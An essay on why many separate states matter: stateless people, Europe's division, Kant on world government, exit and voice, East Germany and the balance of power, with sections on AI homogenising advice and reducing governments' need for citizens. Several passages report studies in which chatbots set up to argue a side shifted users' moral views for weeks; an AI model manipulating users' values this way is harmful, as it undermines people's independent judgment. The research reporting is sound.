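Goodin argues that governments may favour their own citizens only on the presumption that everyone has a state to protect them. Anyone without one becomes the responsibility of all states together, just as a patient mistakenly left off every doctor's list would be the responsibility of all the doctors. The political theorists David Owen and Gillian Brock make this back-up duty a condition of the state system's legitimacy, so a country could govern itself well and still belong to an illegitimate system. As Ochoa Espejo (2025) summarises their view in *Three Responses to Shifting Borders*, people can fully enjoy their rights only if everyone has a state through citizenship and other states protect those whom their own state fails.

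Stateless people are the hardest case for the system, since no country recognises them as citizens. The UN refugee agency counted about 4.4 million at the end of 2024, and the true number is probably higher because many governments do not count them. Myanmar's 1982 citizenship law left most of its Rohingya minority stateless. Forced Migration Review points out that where citizenship passes strictly by descent, stateless parents may have stateless children.

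In the Rohingya case, the state that should act is at least clear. An article in E-International Relations argues that Myanmar should change its law. It contrasts this with the case of the Syrians who fled the civil war, where the world as a whole had a duty to help but nothing determined which countries had to take them in. Goodin concedes that his back-up duty has the same weakness, because it falls on the set of states and not on any particular one, so each can wait for the others. In practice, geography often decides which countries take refugees in. At the end of 2024, low- and middle-income countries hosted about 73 percent of the world's refugees, mostly because they neighbored the countries the refugees had fled.

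Quotas could turn the shared duty into specific duties for each state. In *Refugees and Responsibilities of Justice*, Owen (2018) considers combining quotas with a system for matching refugees to countries, and argues that refugees' own reasons for preferring one country should count. Governments of rich countries have often worked to keep refugees at a distance instead. Ochoa Espejo describes thousands of Hondurans who tried to reach the United States in November 2020 after a hurricane destroyed their homes. Since 2019, Mexico had mobilised some 30,000 troops at American request to contain such people at its southern border. The United States also sent 71,000 asylum seekers back to Mexico to wait for their hearings.

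The back-up duty therefore works badly, especially for those who need it most. The philosopher Parekh writes about people who will never be resettled and who live for long periods outside every political community. Each of the world's nearly 200 governments can say that another is responsible for them. Most people, though, have a government that will at least issue them a passport and take them back.

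### Keeping mistakes in one country

In 1958 the Chinese government forced peasants into communes and took much of their grain, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. Hong Kong and Taiwan, where the policy did not apply, had no famine. Having separate governments there didn't help villagers in Anhui, but it limited the disaster, and the comparison later made it hard to blame the famine entirely on bad weather.

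Countries can also learn from one another about who should belong to the demos. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893. By the time the British Parliament did so for most women over 30, in 1918, New Zealand had held elections for 25 years without any of the predicted disasters. *The Limits of Liberalism* similarly applies Friedrich Hayek's idea of competition as a way of discovering things to borders. The essay argues that what makes a boundary good varies so much with time and place that philosophers cannot work it out in advance, and people have to find it by trial and error. That would help explain why centuries of theory have produced no agreed rule.

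Trial and error works only when governments judge for themselves, and separate governments do not always do so. In 1907 Indiana passed a law for the compulsory sterilisation of people it considered unfit. Other American states copied it, and Denmark followed in 1929, Germany in 1933 and Sweden in 1934. Their legislatures were independent but made the same error because they relied on the same science. The House of Commons rejected a sterilisation bill in 1931, so Britain could still be compared with the countries that had such laws.

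### Divided Europe and united China

The largest claim for having many states is that it made the modern world rich. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that the Roman Empire benefited Europe most by falling and never being restored. At its height it ruled about four-fifths of Europe's people, a share that no later state came close to holding for long. Scheidel examines the moments when somebody might have rebuilt it, such as the reigns of Charlemagne, Charles V and Napoleon, and finds that a great deal of history would usually have had to change for them to succeed. He argues that because Europe stayed divided, rulers had to bargain with merchants and taxpayers, and an idea that one court suppressed could survive at another. After Portugal turned Columbus down, for instance, Castile paid for his voyage.

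*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) tests explanations for why Europe stayed divided while China kept reuniting. Its computer model splits Eurasia into small cells, each of which starts as its own state. Neighbouring states fight, productive land makes a state stronger, and mountains, seas and harsh climates make conquest harder. In the simulations, topography alone was enough to produce a divided Europe and a united China. It was not necessary, though, because the large core of productive land in northern China gave the same result without it. This is good evidence that Europe's division into many states did not depend on anyone's wisdom, but the model does not test whether that division benefited Europe.

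Historians mostly rely on comparison with China to judge what the existence of many states provided. Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming court sent enormous fleets as far as East Africa, then stopped, and there was no rival Chinese court to send its own. Ming emperors banned private overseas trade from 1371 and relaxed the ban only in 1567. In 1661 their Qing successors ordered people along much of the southern coast to move inland, to starve out a rebel regime on Taiwan. A single decision could close thousands of miles of coastline, although many smugglers ignored the rules.

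The comparison between Europe and China is suggestive, but it rests on only two cases. India was divided for most of its history without having an industrial revolution. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz has argued that the richest parts of China kept up with England until the late 18th century, and that coal and colonies explain much of what came after. Europe was also less divided intellectually than politically. The economic historian Joel Mokyr stresses that its scholars shared a language and read one another's books, so its many states had a common market for ideas. If he is right, having many states is most useful when people can see what their neighbours are doing and remain free to do something else.

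Europe's division into many states brought frequent war. By the sociologist Charles Tilly's count, the great powers had a war under way in more than 90 percent of the years of the 16th and 17th centuries. The Thirty Years' War killed several million people. Competition between states also made European armies very good at conquering other peoples. The economic historian Philip Hoffman calculates that Europeans had taken control of 84 percent of the globe by 1914, so a divided Europe destroyed a great deal of political plurality elsewhere. Imperial China had long stretches of internal peace, but when order broke down in such a large state, the result could be worse than most European wars. The Taiping civil war of 1850 to 1864 killed at least 20 million people.

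### Kant against the world state

In his 1795 essay "Perpetual Peace", Immanuel Kant rejected a single world state as a remedy for war. He granted that separate states live under a constant threat of war, but preferred this to one power absorbing the others, because laws lose force as a government's range grows. He expected a universal monarchy to become a "soulless despotism" that crushes what is good in people and then collapses into anarchy. Rawls followed him, predicting that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife.

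Cosmopolitans, who hold that every person's interests count equally wherever she lives, can draw on Kant's own essay to answer the case for many states. Kant argues that states, like individuals, ought to leave their lawless condition and accept common laws, and that the rational outcome would be a world republic. He settles for a voluntary league because states will not agree to anything stronger. His warning is about an empire built by conquest, and it may not apply to a federation with limited powers. In 1992 Thomas Pogge proposed spreading authority over several levels, from the neighbourhood to the world, with no level supreme on everything. Nobody would be stateless under such an arrangement, and local experiments could continue, since they do not require independence. New Zealand, for example, gave women the vote while it was a British colony.

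This reply refutes the claim that a world state must be despotic, but it does less to address the risk that one could become despotic. A federation has to be strong enough to enforce its laws on its members, and if the wrong people captured it, no foreign government would be left to shelter its victims or show that people could live differently. Technology has also weakened the more comforting half of Kant's prediction, that a world despotism would collapse. In 1795 an order from Berlin travelled at the speed of a horse, and a tyranny could be expected to lose control of distant regions. Cheap communication already makes it easier to govern from far away, and AI could do the same for surveillance and administration.

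### Many states, few models

AI could also reduce plurality without eliminating any states. If ministries, schools, doctors and ordinary people in most countries consulted the same few models, their decisions would be legally independent, but many would have a common source, as the sterilisation laws did.

This matters even if the models give good advice. If 190 governments face the same decision and each independently has a 10 percent chance of making a serious mistake, about 19 will get it wrong, and the chance that even half of them do is practically zero. If they all follow one model with the same 10 percent error rate, the average is still 19, but there is a 90 percent chance that none of them errs and a 10 percent chance that all of them do, leaving no country as an example of the better result. Dividing the governments evenly among three such models would cut the chance of universal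 error to one in a thousand, if the models' mistakes are independent.

Different models' policy errors probably aren't independent. *IssueBench* (2025) used about 2.5 million realistic requests for help with writing, covering 212 political issues, to measure which way models' answers leaned. The models had very similar biases on the vast majority of issues. Slanted essays are different from policy errors, but it would be surprising if models that share biases in their writing never shared policy errors.

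The values in models' advice look similar too. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, on subjects such as arranged marriage and duty to parents, framed for users in ten countries. Two other models rated the 840 answers from 1 (family and community first) to 5 (the individual first). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, would suggest for the user's country. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Japan was the exception, with advice 0.43 points less individualist than the survey, perhaps because the models had learned an old stereotype of the Japanese. On whether to challenge a manager, the advice was more deferential than local opinion.

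The exact figures deserve some caution because Jeripity Venkata had to convert survey answers about religion or divorce to the scale AI judges used to rate advice, and a 3 may not mean the same thing on both. The two judges also agreed only moderately with each other. The pattern across countries is harder to dismiss, because if advice varies less than local opinion, the gaps between them will be largest where opinion is furthest from the models' default.

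Models have information about cultural differences even when they don't use it. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested whether models internally represent two countries as more similar when those countries' survey answers are more similar. Across 43 countries, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, compared with 0.25 for geographic distance. Users can bring out some of this knowledge. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, all three models gave less individualist advice when the user named her country. Governments can go further and retrain models with published weights. Convergence is therefore a default that people can partly undo if they notice it and care enough.

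Some people will welcome the default. The widest gap, also 1.85 points, was over whether a woman should keep her career after marriage. A woman in Kano who wants to keep working against her family's wishes may value a foreign model's advice, and it may serve her better than local opinion does. Convergence would still be a loss if it went far enough, because nobody could then learn from a society that had tried something else.

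### Do users move towards the models?

Advice changes a society only if people absorb it, and people do absorb AI writing suggestions to some extent. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 Indians and Americans to write about topics such as their favourite food and festival, some with suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions made the Indians write more like Americans, and even describe their own festivals as an outsider might. The study doesn't establish whether anyone's values changed.

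In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) studied values directly by having 200 American adults advise people with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city. Three-quarters of them first discussed the problem with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything, while the rest read a fixed AI-written text. Immediately afterwards, those who had chatted gave personal interests more weight relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point questionnaire, a small to medium effect. All three models shifted people in much the same direction.

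The shift had disappeared by the next task, which participants did without AI. Rahman and colleagues also detected no convergence in people's value rankings or advice, although they note that a study of this size could miss a change in how widely people differ. Their result is weak evidence of homogenisation, and it comes from a single conversation, with American participants. It does not rule out an effect on people who consult a model every day for years.

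Models set up to persuade have a stronger effect. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write about social media. Those whose writing assistant argued for one side later reported views closer to that side. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate immoral acts on a nine-point scale and then discuss them with a chatbot. When the chatbot was told to argue for stricter judgments, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, they fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and were 7.0 two weeks later. Chats on neutral subjects did not change the ratings. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway, but Teng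 and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) also found that two weeks after a conversation, people still leaned towards the moral principles built into their model.

So the evidence for lasting change comes mainly from models that someone had set up to push people in a particular direction. A government that controlled the models other countries relied on could do that, and the fact that it was foreign might not make people resist. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 American adults debated a chatbot introduced as either American or Chinese, though it was always GPT-4o. Participants trusted the "Chinese" chatbot less as a social partner before the debate, but it changed their minds just as much as the "American" one.

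## What the option of emigrating protects

Someone who sees that another country is better run can move there, if her own government lets her out and the other one lets her in. Leaving a state's territory and authority to live under another is called exit. Exit gives relief to the person who leaves, and it can also put pressure on the state that loses her, because a government that needs taxpayers, workers and soldiers has a reason to treat them well enough that they stay. This pressure can also benefit people who never move.

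Emigration can protect those who leave without pressuring the government to treat those who stay any better. In 1685 Louis XIV revoked the edict that protected French Protestants and forbade them to leave the country. Perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 left anyway, many of them skilled craftsmen, and found safety in places such as England, the Netherlands and Prussia. France lost their skills, but their departure did next to nothing for the Protestants who stayed, who had no legal status again until 1787.

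### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1978) distinguished two responses to a disappointing organisation. A person can exit, as a customer does when he changes shops, or use voice, which means staying and complaining in the hope of improving things. Hirschman thought economists had neglected voice and political scientists had neglected exit.

One of Hirschman's examples of exit comes from the Nambikuara of central Brazil, whom the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss described in 1944. If a chief demanded too much, kept too many women or failed to find enough food, families left and joined a band they thought was better run, so no chief could remain a tyrant for long. But Hirschman adds that societies like this were no match for larger, centralised ones that people could not leave in this way.

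In the 18th century, several writers hoped that exit would restrain European kings too. The French statesman Turgot wrote in 1778 that the refuge America offered would oblige European governments "to be just and enlightened". Montesquieu hoped for similar restraint from the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants move their wealth abroad without leaving a trace. Adam Smith observed that capital, unlike land, can move, so a government that taxed capital too harshly would drive it away.

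By 1978, Hirschman found the threat of capital flight less comforting. It can punish a greedy king, but it can also punish an elected government that wants to tax the rich or distribute land more equally. Exit makes governments attentive to people who can leave and whom they want to keep, who may be a small and privileged group.

Exit can also weaken voice by removing the people most likely to complain. Many socialists and anarchists were among the Europeans who emigrated to America before the First World War, and Hirschman cites a study of Italy that found an inverse relationship between emigration and the socialist vote. The timing fits his suggestion, offered only as a possibility, that emigration helped democracy because governments could more safely extend the vote once many of the discontented had left.

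Hirschman's clearest case of a government responding well to emigration is Ireland. In the late 1950s it was losing about 15 people per thousand each year, mostly to Britain, and people began to speak of a dying country. In 1958 all parties accepted an economic plan meant to keep people at home. Emigration fell considerably in the 1960s, though Hirschman leaves open whether the plan worked or whether Britain's troubled economy had fewer jobs for Irish workers.

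### Tiebout's model

*A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), by the economist Charles Tiebout, gives a more exact account of how moving might discipline government. It starts from the problem that people have a reason to understate how much they want public services, since they hope to enjoy them while others pay. Tiebout argued that at the local level, people reveal what they want by choosing where to live. A family that cares about schools moves to a suburb with good schools and higher taxes, and a golfer picks the town with the municipal course.

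Tiebout's model has seven assumptions. People can move freely to the community that suits them best, and they know what each one offers. They have many communities to choose from. Nobody has to live near a job, because everyone lives on dividends. No community's services help or harm the people of another. Each community has an ideal population, set by something it cannot enlarge, such as the length of its beach. Communities below that size try to attract residents, while those above it try to shed them.

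Tiebout intended the model for towns, and noted that it applied with less force to American states. Even for towns, *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2006), a chapter in *The Tiebout Model at Fifty*, treats the question of whether his theorem "holds" as a distraction, and instead examines the conditions under which the movement of households disciplines governments. Countries are a much harder case than towns, because emigrants need visas and jobs, and often a new language.

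In the strict version of the model, governments don't improve, because each town's taxes and services stay fixed while people sort themselves among the towns. Any pressure to improve comes from the last assumption, that the government of a town with too few residents wants more. The model therefore supports the claim that exit disciplines governments, but only for governments that want people.

### Hume's sleeping passenger

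Some defenders of state authority have argued that anyone who stays in a country has thereby accepted its government. In his 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract*, Hume asked whether a poor peasant or artisan has a free choice to leave when he knows no foreign language or customs and lives from day to day on small wages. He compared this argument to saying that a man consents to a ship captain's rule by staying on board, even though others carried him there asleep and he would drown if he jumped off.

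Hume had a second argument, which would apply even if emigration were easy. People born under an established government generally think they owe it allegiance by birth. Since they don't believe they are choosing, he said, it makes no sense to infer a choice from their staying. He thought the best case of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country knowing its laws, yet he said governments relied less on that person's loyalty than on a native's.

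These arguments defeat the claim that a right to emigrate makes a border legitimate, but not the more modest claim that it makes the border less dangerous. *The Limits of Liberalism* argues that when theorists judge whether a jurisdiction has good boundaries, they give too little weight to whether people can leave, compared with whether people agreed to those boundaries in advance. Hume's peasant gives us a reason to include in this test how many people could afford to leave.

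### An illustrative threshold

Suppose that a person's life at home is worth 100 to her, that life in the best available destination is worth 90, and that moving would cost her 30. The numbers are invented, and the cost includes everything from plane tickets to missing her family. Moving would leave her with 60, so she goes only if life at home falls below 60. In general, she leaves if

home < destination − cost of moving.

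Her government can therefore make her life worse by up to 40 before she leaves. If a bad policy makes life at home worse by 50 but doesn't affect life abroad, she moves and ends up with 60. She is 40 worse off than before, but she can't lose more than that, however bad things get at home.

Now suppose that a policy with worldwide effects takes 50 from both places. Home is then worth 50 and the destination 40, so the new threshold is 10. She stays, although she would have left if home alone had lost more than 40. An equal loss in both places never changes her decision, because it subtracts the same amount from both sides of the inequality. The option of leaving therefore limits only how much worse home can become relative to the destination.

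This holds even if the moving cost is only 10. The threshold after the worldwide policy would then be 30, and she would still stay at home with 50. An open border helps her escape a government that is worse than others, but not a harm that she would also face after moving.

### How many people can leave

Few people live outside the country of their birth. According to the United Nations' *International Migrant Stock 2024* (2025), there were 304 million international migrants in 2024, or 3.7 percent of the world's population. The share was 2.9 percent in 1990, and the Migration Policy Institute puts it at 2.6 percent in 1960. These figures include everyone living abroad at a given time, however long ago they moved. Persecution, conflict, violence and human rights violations had forced about one in six of the 2024 migrants across a border.

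Many more people say they would like to move. For 2025, Gallup interviewed over 144,000 adults in 140 countries and asked whether, ideally, they would move permanently to another country if they had the opportunity. Ray and Pugliese report in *Desire to Move Permanently to U.S. at New Low* that about 15 percent said yes, which is equivalent to roughly 900 million people. The share was 33 percent in sub-Saharan Africa and 25 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean, but also 21 percent in the European Union.

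Few people who want to emigrate take steps to do so. Using Gallup polling from about 2010, Esipova and Ray found in *Nearly 50 Million Worldwide Planning to Migrate Soon* that some 630 million adults wanted to emigrate. About 48 million planned to do so within a year, and 19 million, or 3 percent of those who wanted to go, were taking steps such as applying for visas. Some of the others presumably weren't serious about leaving, but cost and closed borders must have held many of them back.

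The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, but no right to enter another, apart from a right to seek asylum. Governments have often ignored even the right to leave. Cuba required exit permits until 2013, North Korea still forbids its people to leave without permission, and most foreign workers in Qatar needed their employers' consent to leave until 2018.

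For most would-be emigrants today, however, entering another country is harder than leaving their own. In 1939 Cuba and then the United States turned away the *St. Louis*, a ship carrying over 900 passengers, nearly all Jewish refugees from Germany. It returned to Europe, and 254 of them died in the Holocaust. According to the *World Migration Report 2026* (2026) from IOM, the UN's migration agency, restrictions on legal migration push people onto irregular and riskier routes rather than stopping them. The United Nations cites 81,912 recorded deaths of migrants since 2014, more than half by drowning.

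The option of emigrating has protected a minority well, and most people weakly or not at all. Low emigration does not by itself prove this, because a government may behave well to keep people from leaving. A better test is how a government behaves after it closes a border that had been open.

### East Germany before and after the Wall

Until August 1961, East Germans could travel to East Berlin and cross into the western half of the city. West Germany treated them as citizens, and they could find work there and already spoke the language, so leaving was much easier for them than for most emigrants. About 2.7 million people left between 1949 and 1961, from a population of 18 to 19 million, and the young and well trained were especially likely to go.

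Emigration from East Germany had some effect on policy there. In June 1953, Soviet leaders noted that 447,000 people had fled since the start of 1951 and told the East German government to ease its pressure on farmers, shopkeepers and churches. The concessions left out factory workers, whose output quotas the government had just raised. The workers rebelled on 17 June, and Soviet tanks put down the revolt.

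In 1961 the East German government began building the Berlin Wall. Hirschman remarks in his 1978 essay that the government did not follow Ireland in looking for ways to make itself more attractive. In January 1962, five months after closing the border, it introduced conscription. It had relied on volunteers until then, partly because young men who didn't want to serve could go west. This is good evidence that the open border had limited what the government could demand.

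Life in East Germany improved in some ways after 1961. The government still needed productive workers and feared another revolt, so it began economic reforms in 1963, and living standards rose. Some people also kept finding ways out. Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that under authoritarian rule, exit is often the only collective action open to ordinary people. From the 1960s on, West Germany also paid for the release of more than 30,000 political prisoners. This brought the prisoners relief, but it also meant the East German government was paid to get rid of its critics.

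In September 1989, Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria, and tens of thousands left within weeks. Meanwhile, protests grew in Leipzig and other cities. Some marchers shouted "We want out", and others answered "We're staying here". Activists later explained to Hirschman that this answer could also mean "You won't get rid of us". The government opened the Wall on 9 November, and East Germany ceased to exist within a year.

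The events made Hirschman revise his theory. He had mostly seen exit and voice as alternatives, because people who can leave have less reason to stay and protest. Hirschman (1993) concluded in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* that exit and voice had combined to bring down the regime in 1989. Pfaff (2006) later developed a theory of how the two affect collective action in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*.

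East Germany is an unusually favourable case, though. West Germany was richer and already regarded East Germans as citizens, and in 1989 Moscow did not send tanks as it had in 1953. By contrast, China treats North Koreans who cross the border as illegal migrants and may send them back.

### When a state can do without its residents

East Germany built the Wall because it needed the people who were leaving. If AI does most of the work and provides most of the tax revenue, governments could have less reason to care whether people leave. This could happen in many countries at once, without any of them dominating the others.

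Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a worker pays $20,000 a year in tax and uses $15,000 worth of public services. If she emigrates, the government loses $5,000 a year. Now suppose that AI takes over her job, the government taxes the AI's output instead, and her own tax falls to $4,000. If she emigrates then, the government saves $11,000 a year and might be glad to see her go. Other governments can make the same calculation, so she may also find it harder to get into another country.

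Formal work on exit also supports this view. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach has modelled Hirschman's argument as a game in which an organisation's leaders can choose policies that keep members from leaving, or can suppress exit and voice. In his model, members must use resources to develop a voice, but it gives them a share of the gain from avoiding exit. It seems to follow that if leaders lose little when members leave, there is less to share, and members have less reason to develop a voice.

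Two works from 2025 make a broader version of this argument about AI. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that once governments and companies draw their income from AI rather than people's work, they will have less reason to invest in people. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and states have served human interests partly because they could not function without human workers, taxpayers and officials. As AI replaces these people one task at a time, ordinary people could lose influence even if no AI system tries to seize power. The threat to emigrate would also lose force, though neither work is mainly about emigration.

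Drago and Laine take their title from the resource curse, the theory that oil and mineral wealth makes governments less accountable. The evidence for it is contested. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that comparing different countries can mislead. They followed individual countries over long periods, some as far back as 1800, and found that growing reliance on resources did not make those countries more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross re-examined those data in 2014 and found that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took control of it from foreign companies.

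Venezuela shows that an oil state can survive losing a quarter of its population. Nearly 8 million people have left since about 2014, yet Nicolás Maduro's government was still in power a decade later. Emigration also removed many likely opponents from the electorate, since only about 69,000 Venezuelans abroad were registered to vote in the 2024 presidential election. It is hard to find any sign that the departures made the government treat those who remained better. The case is an imperfect test, though, because the oil industry had collapsed and the army had stayed loyal.

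Norway is a counterexample. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it has saved much of the revenue in a public fund. Kuwait and Qatar, which are not democracies, also fund generous services for their citizens. A rich government can afford to treat people well even if it does not need them.

Another reply is that politicians in a democracy need votes more than they need any particular person's taxes. Retired people typically cost the treasury more than they pay in, but few governments want them to leave, because they turn out to vote. This reply is strong for citizens of established democracies, but weaker for resident foreigners, who cannot vote in national elections, and for people in countries where elections decide little. Even in a democracy, votes count only if officials and soldiers accept the result, and a ruler with automated replacements for them would need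 their cooperation less.

No government yet gets most of its revenue from automated work. Income taxes and social security contributions, most of which come from wages, still supply roughly half of tax revenue in the average rich country. If automated work does become the main source of revenue, governments will worry more about companies and investors leaving than about workers leaving. A data centre is nearly as hard to move as a farm, but its owner can build the next one elsewhere. The power to threaten to leave would then belong mainly to the people Smith had in mind, who could take their capital anywhere.

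### Cheaper moves

AI may also make emigration easier. Hume's peasant could not leave, partly because he knew no foreign language. A phone can now translate a lease, a job interview or a conversation with a doctor. Remote work lets some people keep their jobs when they move, and since 2020 dozens of countries have offered visas to foreigners who work online. If these changes cut the moving cost in the earlier example from 30 to 10, the person would leave once life at home fell below 80, so her government could take only 20 from her before she left, instead of 40.

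For most of the 900 million people who would like to move, translation will not be enough, because they also need permission to enter. Countries such as Canada and Australia choose many of their immigrants for their skills, and if AI can do that work more cheaply, they will have less reason to let those people in. Remote work also allows someone in Lagos to earn a London salary, which may improve her life a good deal, but it isn't exit from the state because she still lives under Nigerian law.

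How people receive the income from AI could matter as much as the technology. In Tiebout's model, residents could live anywhere because they lived on dividends. Someone with shares in AI companies might be as free to move, since she would still receive her dividends abroad, but someone who depends on a payment from her own government might lose it by leaving. Alaska already pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund and stops paying those who move away for good. If people depended on a similar national payment for their whole income, it would be much easier for their government to keep them from leaving and to mistreat them.

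### Effects that follow the emigrant

People could not emigrate from a system whose effects were worldwide, however cheap travel became. If one government's AI set the terms on which every country got medical advice or financial services, a person who disliked those terms would find them at her destination too. Even if the system treated countries differently, moving would not always help. The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 also covered foreigners inside the United States, so moving to San Francisco would not have helped the mathematician in Lyon unless she also changed her nationality.

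She could still have changed models, which is exit in the customer's sense that Hirschman started from. This works only while someone else offers a comparable system and the dominant government cannot stop them. Otherwise she would have to rely on voice. Hirschman observed that owners of capital in the largest countries put more effort into influencing public opinion and policy because they had "no place else to go", and American citizens who disliked their government's AI might do the same through votes, courts and newspapers. A citizen of Kenya or Portugal would have no vote in Washington and would depend on her own government having something to bargain with.

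## How rival powers kept one electorate from ruling others

When a government bargains with other countries on behalf of its people, its leverage comes mostly from what it can withhold and the harm it can do. In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30 percent on imported steel, which pleased steelworkers in Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia. German steelworkers could not vote in those states, but the European Union won a case against the tariffs at the World Trade Organization and prepared to tax about $2.2 billion of American goods. These included citrus from Florida, where 537 votes had decided the last presidential election. Bush dropped the tariffs in December 2003, more than a year before they were due to end. American companies that used steel had also complained, but the European threat gave him a reason to consider people who could not vote for him.

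Suppose that a government cares only about its own voters. It will then harm foreigners if

gain at home > chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation.

This inequality doesn't include the harm to the foreigners, which affects the decision only if it makes someone more likely to retaliate, or to retaliate more harshly. Retaliation might mean lost trade, war or a hostile coalition. A balance of power deters even the strongest state, which could beat any single opponent but not all of them together. Under such a balance, foreigners may still suffer from a state's decisions, but they are less likely to be ruled by it without a vote.

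### Protection through one's own government

This protection is only as good as the government that provides it, and people whose government other states refuse to recognise may get none. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, found that European states never conquered territory from one another's established colonies between 1815 and 1914. In the same period they fought eighteen wars inside Europe, by a count Goettlich cites, and conquered a large part of Africa and Asia.

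In September 1898 a small French expedition and a much larger British-led force met at Fashoda, on the upper Nile. Both countries prepared for war, but France withdrew without a fight. About two weeks before the meeting, the same army had killed some 10,000 Sudanese at Omdurman and lost about 50 of its own men.

Goettlich thinks this restraint came mainly from causes other than fear of a rival's strength. European law protected borders that Europeans had agreed, officials believed in a shared civilising mission, and small settler populations worried that a war among themselves would encourage revolts. Under either explanation, the restraint did not extend to the Sudanese. The British government considered French interests because France could retaliate if they were ignored and because the British regarded it as a civilised state, but nobody with that standing represented the Sudanese killed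 at Omdurman.

### Does power tend to balance?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known account of why power should balance without anyone planning it. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he reasoned that states have no government above them, so they must look after their own survival. When one state grows much stronger than the rest, the others arm themselves or form alliances, because the strongest state is best able to threaten them. States that fail to do this suffer, and others learn from their example. Balances should therefore keep forming even if every state would prefer to dominate.

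Much of the evidence that rival powers stop one state from dominating the others came from modern Europe, where coalitions stopped Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) uses eight case studies from other times and places, covering more than 2,000 years, to examine whether threatened states tried to balance against a rising power and whether they succeeded. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects the full studies, which run from Assyria's expansion after 900 BC, through Greece, Rome, India and China, to the Americas and early modern East Asia.

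The results contradict any theory that international systems tend towards balance. Assyria, Rome, the Mauryan empire in India and the Qin in China all came to dominate the states around them. Their neighbours often tried to balance against them, but each hoped that others would bear the burden, and many could not tell which rival was most dangerous until it was too late. A conqueror's success also depended on whether it could govern what it took. Assyria became far more formidable once it began turning defeated kingdoms into provinces.

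Victoria Hui, one of the nine, has also written a book comparing ancient China with early modern Europe. Qin, one of seven large Chinese states, destroyed the other six between 230 and 221 BC. It had reformed its army and taxes, and it used bribes and separate deals to break up coalitions against it. Hui rejects the idea that Europe was destined to have checks and balances and China to have a single ruler. She gives strategy a larger role than Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues do, since geography was enough to produce both outcomes in their computer model.

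In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a 2009 review of four books, the political scientist Daniel Nexon concluded that the evidence rules out the stronger versions of the theory but might not rule out a weak one. Balancing was slow to protect people even in Europe, which a defender of the theory could call a better guide to industrial states than ancient empires are. France's enemies needed seven coalitions and more than twenty years to defeat the revolutionary and Napoleonic armies, and for much of that time the Dutch lived under governments that France had imposed or controlled.

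### The death of states

For small states, a more direct test is how often they disappeared. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. From 1816 to 1945, a state died every three years on average. There are now about three times as many states, so the same risk per state would mean about one death a year. Roughly a quarter of the states of that period died violently at some point. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back.

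A balance among strong states can destroy a weak one. In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others, while a state's own power had only a tenuous connection with its survival. Each rival fears that the other will seize the territory between them, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Between 1772 and 1795, Austria, Prussia and Russia divided up Poland, partly to keep any one of them from gaining more than the others.

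Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Exceptions include North Vietnam's conquest of the South in 1975 and Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990, which a US-led coalition reversed within seven months. Fazal attributes the change mainly to a norm against taking another state's territory by force. The United States helped write this norm into the UN Charter. Nuclear weapons and the memory of two world wars also gave the great powers reasons to avoid a third, and trade gave states access to foreign resources without conquest.

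Safe borders did not always help the people inside them. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who argues that safe borders freed the rulers of weak states from worrying about defence. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, did not need a strong army to protect his frontiers and could concentrate on enriching himself, while most Zaireans got little from the norm that protected their state.

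### Small states under American primacy

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, no state came close to matching the United States. Waltz expected others to combine against it eventually. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth replied in a 2008 book that the United States was too powerful for that, and could push hard for changes in the international system without provoking a coalition. An essay in *World Out of Balance* (2011), a special journal issue on their book, noted that European defence spending had fallen since the Cold War, and that states kept working with Washington after the Iraq war when it suited them or they had to.

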